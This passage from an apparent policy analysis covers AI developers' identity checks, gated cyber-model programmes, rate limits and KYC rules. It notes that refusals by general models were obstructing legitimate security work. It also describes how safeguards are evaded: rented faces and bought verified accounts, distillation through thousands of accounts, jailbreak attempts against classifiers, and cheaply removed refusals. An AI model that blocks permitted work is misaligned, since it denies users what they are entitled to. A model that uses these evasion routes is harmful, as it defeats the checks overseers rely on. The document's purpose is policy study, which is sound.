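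The help page's wording is broader, since a "routine" check need not follow a flag. The October prompts could have been routine or have followed a flag. Russian users may have received them because Anthropic had noticed a VPN, but the people who complained did not know the reason.

The new policy covers only the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. But by August, Anthropic's help page included a procedure for checking organisations.

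If Anthropic would otherwise have banned a flagged user, offering an identity check can keep them as a customer. This friction costs the company little, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept the same friction for customers in good standing.

### Protests and the threat to leave

Claude users objected to Persona as much as to the check. Founders Fund, the investment firm led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The chat service Discord had chosen Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after similar protests. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes an automated Reddit thread summary that described the community as "overwhelmingly against" Anthropic's policy. It also quotes Persona's chief operating officer saying during the Discord dispute that Thiel had no role in running the company.

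If enough of these users left, rivals would gain customers and Anthropic would gain little safety. Users could more credibly threaten to leave OpenAI in 2025, when a programmer who disliked its identity check could switch to Claude. By the summer of 2026, someone who left Claude to avoid Persona might have to go through Persona at OpenAI too. When both companies use similar checks, users have less reason to leave either one, even if the companies have no agreement.

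Angry posts are a poor guide to how many people cancel. The two companies' help pages give no figures for how many people complete the check or leave because of it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, most participants gave up when asked for an identity document, but they had little at stake.

Checking only suspicious accounts can be worthwhile for a developer even if many of those users refuse. The hypothetical developer from the earlier worked example would lose $60 million a year if a universal check drove away 3% of its 10 million users. Suppose it instead checks the 1% of accounts that look most suspicious, and 30% of those users leave. Losing these 30,000 customers costs it $6 million, and running the checks costs at most $5 million. If the checked accounts are responsible for half of the harm that the universal check would have averted, the developer's share of the benefit is $15 million.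 That exceeds the total cost of at most $11 million, so the selective check, unlike the universal one, is worthwhile even for a selfish company.

### Whose losses the checks prevent

Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. OpenAI, in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, cites compliance and security. Both sets of reasons are broad enough to cover harm to the company and to strangers, so the triggers for a check are more informative about which harm it addresses.

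| What leads to a check | What the developer protects for itself | What other people may gain |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an advanced OpenAI model | Its models, from distillation | Banned users find it harder to return |
| A flag on a Claude account | A customer it might otherwise ban | Anthropic may connect the account with earlier misuse |
| Signs of resale or an unsupported country | Its models and its legal position | Hostile groups need more effort to get access |
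| Signs that a user is under 18 | Its legal position and reputation | Young users may get more protection |

The developer itself has something to lose in every row. That fits the commercial explanation, because companies seem more willing to ask for identity documents when they would bear much of the harm themselves. OpenAI's limit of one account per person is also consistent with an effort to stop distillation through thousands of accounts.

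But the same check can serve both purposes. A company that links a banned extortionist to a new account protects the next victim, whatever its reason for checking identity. Anthropic's phrase "certain capabilities" may also refer to dangerous capabilities. Companies have good reason to be vague about what triggers a check, since attackers could use a precise list to avoid one.

### Guessing first and asking for papers later

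OpenAI uses a milder method to check age. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company's system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. It may do this even if the user has given a date of birth.

When OpenAI suspects that a ChatGPT user is a minor, it keeps the account active but adds limits on subjects such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. An adult can remove these limits by giving the verification company Persona a selfie or an identity document, or possibly both in Italy. OpenAI then stops estimating that person's age.

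As with Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, only the doubtful cases go through the more demanding check. If the estimate were wrong for 2% of 10 million adults, an error rate invented for illustration, 200,000 would have a reason to show their face or a document, and the other 9.8 million would notice nothing. OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates are "not perfect" but gives no error rate on the page.

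Mistakes also do limited damage, because an adult whom OpenAI takes for a teenager can still use ChatGPT. The same mistake has harsher consequences on Claude, since Anthropic allows only adults to use it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that in December 2025 Anthropic said it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts.

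Age estimation spares most people from having to show a document, but OpenAI analyses how they use the service to decide who should. Someone who dislikes this analysis can avoid it only by verifying their age, if their account offers the option.

Age is easier to estimate than intent. Developers can probably recognise many teenagers from their school timetables and homework. But a careful attacker may behave exactly like a security researcher, so a developer that asks for identification only when behaviour looks suspicious would never ask that attacker.

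### Breached files, missing papers and rented faces

Identity documents are worth stealing, and Persona also runs checks for companies such as Reddit and LinkedIn. The Next Web reports that a security incident left about 2,500 Persona files accessible, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Song called the exposed material harmless website code and denied that the incident was a breach. Even if that is right, a later incident could be worse, and people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

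The best reply to privacy concerns is to delete the data quickly. For ChatGPT's age checks, Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. But the terms a forum poster quoted for organisation verification allowed Persona to keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last contact with it.

Privacy law discourages identity checks by making developers liable for mishandled data, although liability for misuse of their systems encourages such checks. Illinois, for example, imposes penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation on companies that collect face geometry without proper consent. A developer that got consent wrong for 50,000 residents could owe at least $50 million, if each resident counted as one violation.

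Checks also exclude people who have no acceptable document, or whose document the software cannot process correctly. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes trying to verify with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer had a passport with a matching English name but could not submit it. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, sent a screen capture instead of a photo of the card and found that the organisation could no longer apply.

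These people posed no evident danger, and a staff member could have resolved both cases in a few minutes. Human review costs money and gives fraudsters someone to deceive, but without it people face friction for reasons as arbitrary as the language of their identity card.

People who pass an identity check may use the service differently afterwards. Someone who has linked a passport to an account may hesitate to ask about an illness or a protest. Free users lose more anonymity than paying customers, because a bank card already identifies most people who pay.

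It is not entirely clear when Anthropic may give the authorities a user's passport, which would matter to an activist. On its help page, Anthropic says it discloses verification data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only in response to valid legal processes. The July privacy policy, which the tracking site ConductAtlas compares with the old one, is broader, and lets Anthropic give personal data to the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or address illegal activity.

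Attackers can pay to get past identity checks. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports a trade in synthetic documents and stand-in account holders. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), citing a Telegram channel, describes intermediaries who pay people from other countries to verify accounts for Russian users. Life.ru receives state funding and its source is weak, but the two reports are consistent.

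Identity checks still have some use even though people buy and sell verified accounts. If a check requires a live selfie, sellers need a willing person as well as a document for each account, and buyers may still lose the account later. But for a single attacker with some money, the check may add little more than the price of a verified account.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

Many of these objections arise because a passport reveals far more than the developer needs to know. To enforce an age limit, a developer needs to know only whether the user is old enough. Yoti's *Data Privacy* states that Yoti, an age-checking company, examines the person, deletes the personal information and tells its client only whether the person is over or under the limit, or their age in years. SQ Magazine (2026) reports that Yoti handles Claude's age checks, while Persona handles its identity checks.

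Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in some American states also require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to app developers, and that Claude's app turns away anyone the store identifies as under 18. Anthropic never sees an identity document, but the user still has to trust the store or Yoti with personal information.

A cryptographic credential can reduce that trust further. A government office checks a person's papers once and digitally signs a set of facts about them, which the person keeps on a phone. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that a validly signed credential contains an early enough birth date, without revealing the date or the person's name. This can work without the office learning which website asked.

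The same method could help against banned users who return. Suppose each person's credential contains one secret number, k, which never leaves the phone. For each service, the phone calculates a pseudonym

P = H(k, service)

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also proves that k comes from a valid credential. One person always gets the same P at OpenAI, so a second account would be obvious and a ban would last. The same person's P at Anthropic would look unrelated, so the two companies could not combine their records.

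OpenAI and Anthropic have not moved in this direction for their ordinary identity checks. Both still require a physical document and refuse digital ones, including mobile driving licences. They may doubt that they can verify digital documents from dozens of countries, or they may want the user's name. A pseudonym would not help a developer that has to report a dangerous user to the police, and it would prevent companies from recognising an attacker who splits a project between them. People could also rent out their credentials, as some reportedly now rent out their faces.

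## Gated access and rate limits: when restricting a model pays

AI developers used waiting lists before they asked users for identity documents. In 2021, programmers had to apply and wait for access to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. OpenAI later opened its models to almost everyone, and in 2026 it began to restrict access to some of them again.

### The early gates come down

OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021, saying that progress with safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Its newer models followed instructions better, and it gave developers a free filter to catch harmful content. It also monitored for misuse and could review an application before launch. Tens of thousands of developers already had access, and the company expected that more developers would find more good uses.

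OpenAI still admitted only developers in supported countries, and it banned all adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones.

OpenAI's image generator also went from restricted to open access in six months. According to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022), 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users had access in March 2022. By September there was no waiting list, and more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

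In April 2024, OpenAI let people use ChatGPT without creating an account. *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) describes making such tools broadly available as core to the company's mission, and says the change was for people who were curious about AI but did not want to sign up. Someone without an account is hard to ban, since there is no account to close. OpenAI also knew less about these users, and it compensated by blocking a wider range of subjects for them.

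Both changes brought in customers and replaced a check on the user with content safeguards. This fits the commercial explanation and OpenAI's stated reasons equally well.

### Trusted Access for Cyber, step by step

By 2026, OpenAI's models were good enough at hacking that relying on content safeguards alone hindered security workers. Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 February, let individuals who passed an identity check use the existing models with fewer interruptions, and gave some security teams more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

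In April, the company announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added further tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this model to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps in studying malware.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how, in May, the response to a request depended on the user's tier. In one example, the user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system flagged the chat or the model declined to write the exploit, but the same model wrote it for a verified user. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, the verified user's model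 declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built the attack and tried it successfully on a test server.

OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Customers admitted to the top tier therefore gained fewer refusals more than greater capability. Refusals also promoted the programme, because the notice shown to blocked users included a link to join it.

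In August, OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name Daybreak, which it already used for its security products. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The table combines those results with OpenAI's access rules as of the end of November.

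| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Advanced requests completed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | General models with the usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |
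| GPT-6 Cyber | Red businesses that pass a further review | OpenAI's newest security model | Not yet released |

Blue barely improved on the standard model because the test used only the kind of requests that OpenAI reserves for Red and left out the milder work Blue is meant for. The 95% also doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber did the work better. In OpenAI's other tests, the specialised model beat the general one at some tasks and did worse at others, partly because it sometimes wrote less detailed reports.

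The programme has also become more demanding. OpenAI announced in August that all individual members would need a hardware security key from 1 September, but later gave existing members until 1 October. The key is a small device that stores a passkey, a secret that proves the owner's identity. The passkey never leaves the device, so a thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members without a key return to the standard level but can keep using ChatGPT.

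The arrangement costs little money, but its rules can be strict. A passkey stored on a phone does not count, and OpenAI rejects two models of key. A member who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot bypass the protection.

Approved users also have to turn on reduced refusals, which are off by default. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. An independent researcher who has passed every check may therefore still have to choose between the strongest model and one that refuses less.

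### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with stricter access limits than OpenAI's programme, which offered relaxed versions of models the public could already use. Glasswing was the main way to use Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that Anthropic had not released to the public.

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It started with a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it invited about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

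The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. It reported that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

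Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to judge its data. He also called the project "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the idea that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

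The larger number of fixes at some partners suggests that the programme did some good. But the count of 10,000 flaws does not show how much of that good came from restricting the model, since the partners would presumably have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. The restriction helped by giving them time to fix flaws before attackers could use the same model, so the number fixed in that time would be a better measure.

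OpenAI also restricts access to a model for biology, GPT-Rosalind. Developers need different evidence from applicants for a biology model than for a security model. A security firm can show a contract that permits it to test a client's network, but a biologist with a new idea about a virus has no equivalent document. The developer can check where the biologist works and whether the institution supervises dangerous experiments, but it has to rely heavily on that institution.

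### Why a developer would choose this friction

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that refusals were already slowing down security workers on all the leading models. Filling in an access form is a small burden for someone whose advanced requests fail 98 times out of 100. The developer loses little by requiring the form and gains business that refusals would have turned away.

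Developers can charge for a restricted service. TrustList, a software directory, lists GPT-6 Cyber at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, which it describes as well above the price of the general GPT-6 models (*GPT-6-Cyber*, 2026). The difference may not all be profit, because a specialised model may cost more to run and review.

OpenAI also offers its restricted models indirectly. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that lets approved companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into services they sell. Their clients get the results but no direct access to the models. OpenAI has to vet only the partner, which already knows its clients and their systems. A small company may therefore benefit from a restricted model without its staff having to prove their identity.

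Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this strategy the "best of both worlds" for the two companies, because it lets them control dangerous abilities and make money from them while they consider going public.

### How far the claim about friction survives

The programmes of 2026 show that developers do sometimes restrict access, but the evidence much better supports the narrower claim that they avoid friction for most of their customers. OpenAI kept its ordinary models open while it built the tiers, and it still lets many people try ChatGPT without an account, as OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains, although not in most of Europe. The people who face forms, keys and reviews are specialists who get something in return.

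Commercial motives do not fully explain these access restrictions. OpenAI tells customers that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and it turns away individuals who would presumably pay for Red. If the tiers existed only to charge specialists more, refusing their money would make little sense. Reviewing a freelancer may cost more than the freelancer would spend, but concern about misuse is at least as plausible a reason.

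Glasswing is harder to reconcile with the claim because Anthropic kept its best model from nearly all its customers for about two months. Suppose the hypothetical developer from the earlier worked example has a new model that would raise its yearly margin by $20 on each of its 10 million users, or $200 million in all. Holding the model back for two months would cost about $33 million. If 200 selected organisations paid $100,000 each in the meantime, the developer would recover $20 million and still be about $13 million worse off. If it bears 10% of any harm, it would accept that loss only if the delay averted more than about $130 million of harm.

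Anthropic gave a reason for restricting Mythos that had nothing to do with revenue. It said in June that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and that to its knowledge no developer had built them. The company may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and it surely welcomed the publicity. A disaster traced to Mythos would also have damaged it badly, so even a selfish developer might have waited.

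In August, OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because testing showed that it had critical hacking abilities. These two delays are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that developers put revenue first.

Neither company restricted access for long. A week after expanding Glasswing, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with classifiers that diverted dangerous requests. By late November, OpenAI's ordinary customers could use GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards. As with GPT-3 in 2021, the developer restricted who could use the model until it had a content safeguard it was willing to rely on. It then opened the model and kept access restrictions only for what the safeguard blocked. Developers seem willing to accept widespread friction for a few months when the danger is new and serious, and to work hard to replace the restrictions that cause it.

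Some of the restrictions were not the developers' choice. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the US government asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. We can infer very little about OpenAI's own preferences from a restriction the government requested.

### Deciding who gets in

A developer that restricts a model needs a rule for deciding who gets access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes "differential access", in which developers provide hacking abilities in ways that help defenders more than attackers. A developer can promote access to the least dangerous abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even then, some defenders should get access, because they need time to prepare for attackers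 who will eventually have similar abilities.

The choice depends on the defender as well as the model. A large security company can probably make good use of an exploit-writing model and guard it properly. A small water utility may need protection more, but lack the staff to use such a model safely. It may benefit more from a service that someone else runs than from direct access.

OpenAI roughly follows this pattern. It promotes general models to everyone, manages access through Blue and Red, and denies GPT-6 Cyber to all but a few organisations. When Anthropic selected organisations for Glasswing, it gave more weight to how many people depend on their software, which makes sense when the aim is to repair shared software quickly. This is a poor rule for a permanent service, because most honest security workers do not maintain software that 100 million people use.

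In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools. University laboratories develop many such tools and give them away, so they have no sales revenue to cover the time spent reviewing applicants. The commercial case for restricting access is therefore weakest for tools that nobody sells, however dangerous they may be.

Tiered access also raises a technical problem, because the model that everyone uses is trained to refuse dangerous requests but still contains the dangerous knowledge. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users, but that version mostly removes refusals from a model that already has the skill. Training two large models from scratch, one with the dangerous material and one without, would be very expensive.

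Modular pretraining, an approach published in July 2026, is meant to keep some kinds of knowledge separable within a single training run, so that a developer can leave them out for the public and include them for approved users. If it works in the largest models, jailbreaking the public version would extract much less of that knowledge, and approved virologists could still get what they need. Like data filtering, it would suit biology better than hacking.

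### Rate limits

Most usage limits exist because computing capacity is scarce. A developer has a fixed number of chips at any moment, and a few heavy users could slow the service for everyone. Limits also let developers charge more for subscriptions with higher caps. A developer would need such limits even if nobody misused its models, so they are weak evidence of concern about safety.

A rate limit designed for safety would target misuse that requires many requests. It could slow someone who scans thousands of companies for flaws, runs fake dating profiles that talk to tens of thousands of people, or collects answers to train a rival model. It would do little against someone who needs one dangerous answer. Each run of the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which would not look like unusual use for a busy programmer.

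The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, through a network that had over 3,500 accounts at its peak. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, the campaign would have needed some 16,400 accounts to collect as much. That is nearly five times the reported peak, but fewer than the 20,000 accounts that one reseller network ran at once. The same cap would have cut off many honest programmers before midday, because their software sends requests automatically.

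A cap on blocked requests would cause less friction than a cap on all requests. In Anthropic's test of its 2026 classifiers, attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak. If each account were limited to 20 blocked requests a day, one account would need about 27 years to make that many attempts. Most customers would never reach the cap, although a biologist or security worker might reach it by mid-morning.

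With 1,000 accounts, however, the attacker would finish in 10 days. A per-account cap works only if accounts are hard to obtain. OpenAI's rule of one verified account per person would make such a cap much stronger, but it would mean asking everyone for identification. A developer could avoid that by giving unverified accounts a low cap and raising it for people who verify or who have paid for a long time.

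Gated access also lets a developer allow high usage for important work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month to protect its networks. A limit high enough for NATO would not hinder a criminal gang if it applied to every customer, so the developer has to identify NATO and give it a separate limit.

### Small defenders and other countries

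Attackers also target organisations that are too small to get access to restricted models. Axios, citing a Verizon report, says that at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software flaw. High prices and changing access rules make it practically impossible for such companies to use the most advanced American models consistently.

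Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, replied that companies could find plenty of flaws with cheaper models they already had. Aisle, a security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. The comparison covers a single program, and Aisle's expertise probably contributed a lot.

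Venables's reply is reassuring for small defenders, but it weakens the case for restricting Mythos. If experts can find serious flaws with cheap public models, expert attackers can do so too, and restricting Mythos protects people less than Anthropic suggested. The restriction matters most for capabilities that public models lack, which may have more to do with turning flaws into working attacks than with finding them.

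Small companies can also benefit without access to the model, because a repair to a common operating system or browser protects everyone who installs it. Glasswing was based on this reasoning. Such repairs do not protect software that a company wrote for itself, or old equipment that nobody updates.

OpenAI responded to the criticism in September with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for organisations that protect essential services. Anthropic wrote in June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

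Other countries depend on American companies and, increasingly, the American government for access. Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions. OpenAI works with NATO, and in September it offered access to Ukraine's government, after a year in which the country's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents. A hospital in a country without such ties to Washington may face the same attackers with weaker tools. But extending access everywhere would make vetting harder, because a developer in San Francisco has little idea which institutions in a distant country are genuine.

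### Favouritism and the limits of vetting

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Access can decide which security company has the better product, so a developer that chooses who gets it also favours some companies over others. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools, so they may be vetting their own competitors.

OpenAI anticipated the objection, writing in April that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promising clear, objective criteria that it would increasingly automate. Its current criteria are vaguer. One is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which an established company can demonstrate far more easily than an unknown researcher. Published acceptance rates and an outside appeals process would make favouritism easier to detect.

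Government control over who receives a model could be fairer than a company's, since officials answer to voters, but a government can also use access to reward its friends. The experience of June 2026 was discouraging. After the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", and dozens of other security leaders warned that the crackdown might weaken American defences.

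Vetting also depends on applicants telling the truth and on the developer checking them properly. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee that it would readmit them. The fault may have been harmless, but it affected verification, which the rest of the programme relies on.

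The developer can rely less on the initial decision by restricting what approved users do afterwards. OpenAI monitors use, limits access to named projects and forbids members to pass access on to their customers, except through the partner programme. It accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that the organisation has registered in advance, so a stolen key doesn't work from the thief's own computer. An employee could still misuse the model from the office, and the developer would have to notice from the requests themselves that no client had authorised the work.

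## Know-your-customer duties and liability: rules that change who pays

OpenAI and Anthropic vet some of their customers voluntarily, and either company could stop at any time. A law could make such checks last by requiring every provider to run them, so that customers couldn't avoid them by switching providers, or by making developers pay for more of the harm that people do with their models. In the earlier worked example, the developer would adopt an identity check if all its rivals did, or if the share of the harm it paid for rose from 10% to about 22%.

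### How banks check their customers

American banks have to collect and verify each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. They turn away people on government sanctions lists, watch later transactions for unusual patterns and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a similar system for biological AI and point out that identity checks and monitoring depend on each other. A bank needs monitoring to catch gradual misuse and the customer's real name to trace it to someone.

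A bank can't attract customers by promising not to ask questions, because regulators can punish it for skipping a required check on a customer even if they don't prove that harm followed. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges over its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

These duties are expensive. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had spent about $2.4 billion in a year on checks against money laundering and sanctions evasion. Their systems raised around 16 million alerts, and the banks sent the authorities some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The institute wants lighter rules, so it had a reason to emphasise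 waste, and a report with no immediate follow-up may still help a later investigation.

The benefits are harder to measure. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. This figure doesn't count criminals who gave up or paid a launderer a large fee because of the checks, so it doesn't prove that the checks fail. AI developers would also struggle to count the attacks that identity checks prevented.

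### Checks on people who rent computers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend banks' know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out computing power. The companies would identify customers who rented enough of it to train a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold.

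The friction for customers would depend on the computing threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set the reporting threshold for developers at 10²⁶ operations. A customer with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach it. At that threshold, almost no start-up or university would ever have to prove its identity. But the scheme would do little about the misuse of existing models, since someone can train away an open model's refusals for less than $200.

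In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to tell the department when any such customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would have had to ask every customer to find out who was foreign. The same difficulty led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026.

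In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on which part of the department's proposed rule rested, and the department had still not issued a final rule by the end of that year. More ambitious plans still include checks on computing customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists them among 11 mechanisms that could enforce a halt to very large training runs.

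### Synthetic DNA, the closest precedent

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a sequence to a company that makes and ships it. A careful supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and also checks the customer. It needs both checks because the same DNA can be used for legitimate research or to cause harm. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus, so when a sequence matches, the supplier should ask who wants it and why.

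A supplier that screens orders has to pay for software and for biologists to review the matches, and some of its customers wait longer. A rival that skips screening can charge less, while strangers bear most of the risk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the industry supports mandatory screening. One would expect that support from companies worried about cheaper rivals, but the paper also lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the risks.

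Voluntary screening left large gaps. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, a team that included Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments.

The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024, the Biden administration drew up a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and the replacement took 18 months.

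The new policy, released on 5 November 2026, will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from government-approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Science*. The suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by about October 2027.

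Experts quoted in the article welcomed the policy but found several gaps. Suppliers have to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), and Esvelt warned that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies. An attacker can split a project between AI models in the same way. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must do much of the enforcement, and Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure that it would get the money.

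The policy also omits researchers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress can close this gap and that the legislative text already exists. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers anyway. This seems plausible, because running one system may be simpler than running two. Hopkins expects a similar effect abroad, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules.

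In October 2024, Britain's government also published guidance that asked suppliers to check both sequences and customers but did not require them to. Hopkins lists Britain, the EU and New Zealand among the places with initiatives parallel to America's.

Even a widely adopted rule would leave some suppliers that don't screen well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, a single order to a randomly chosen supplier would fail 72% of the time. But an attacker who tried three suppliers would have about a 63% chance of getting the order filled by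 at least one.

An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would be even more likely to succeed, so Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers and governments to keep that information vague. Failed orders would also need consequences. If suppliers reported them and shared the customer's name, trying three companies would be much riskier than trying one.

### Letting universities vouch for researchers

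Feldman and colleagues want to apply checks before anyone orders DNA, when a researcher uses AI to design a protein or a genome. They argue that inspecting content works badly in biology. Users can get around keyword filters. Searches for similar sequences find known pathogens but, because they rely on similarity, miss anything sufficiently new. Current tools also can't reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be toxic or a virus will cause disease. Even when a company can't tell whether a design is dangerous, it can still decide whether to trust the person who made it.

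Their proposal has three tiers:

- A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and vouches for the work. The company that hosts the model decides which institutions to trust and excludes people on government sanctions lists.
- The host screens the model's outputs and compares anything suspicious with the researcher's stated purpose. A sequence that resembles influenza would be unremarkable from someone who develops influenza vaccines, but would prompt a review if the user had claimed to study mitochondria.
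- The host looks for patterns over months, such as repeated flagged outputs. A human has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

The requirements would be stricter for more dangerous models. A small protein model might be open to most institutions, while a model that can design whole genomes might be available only to those with strong oversight. Independent researchers could get access through a sponsoring institution. The host could cut off any user who misbehaved, as well as any institution that repeatedly vouched for such users.

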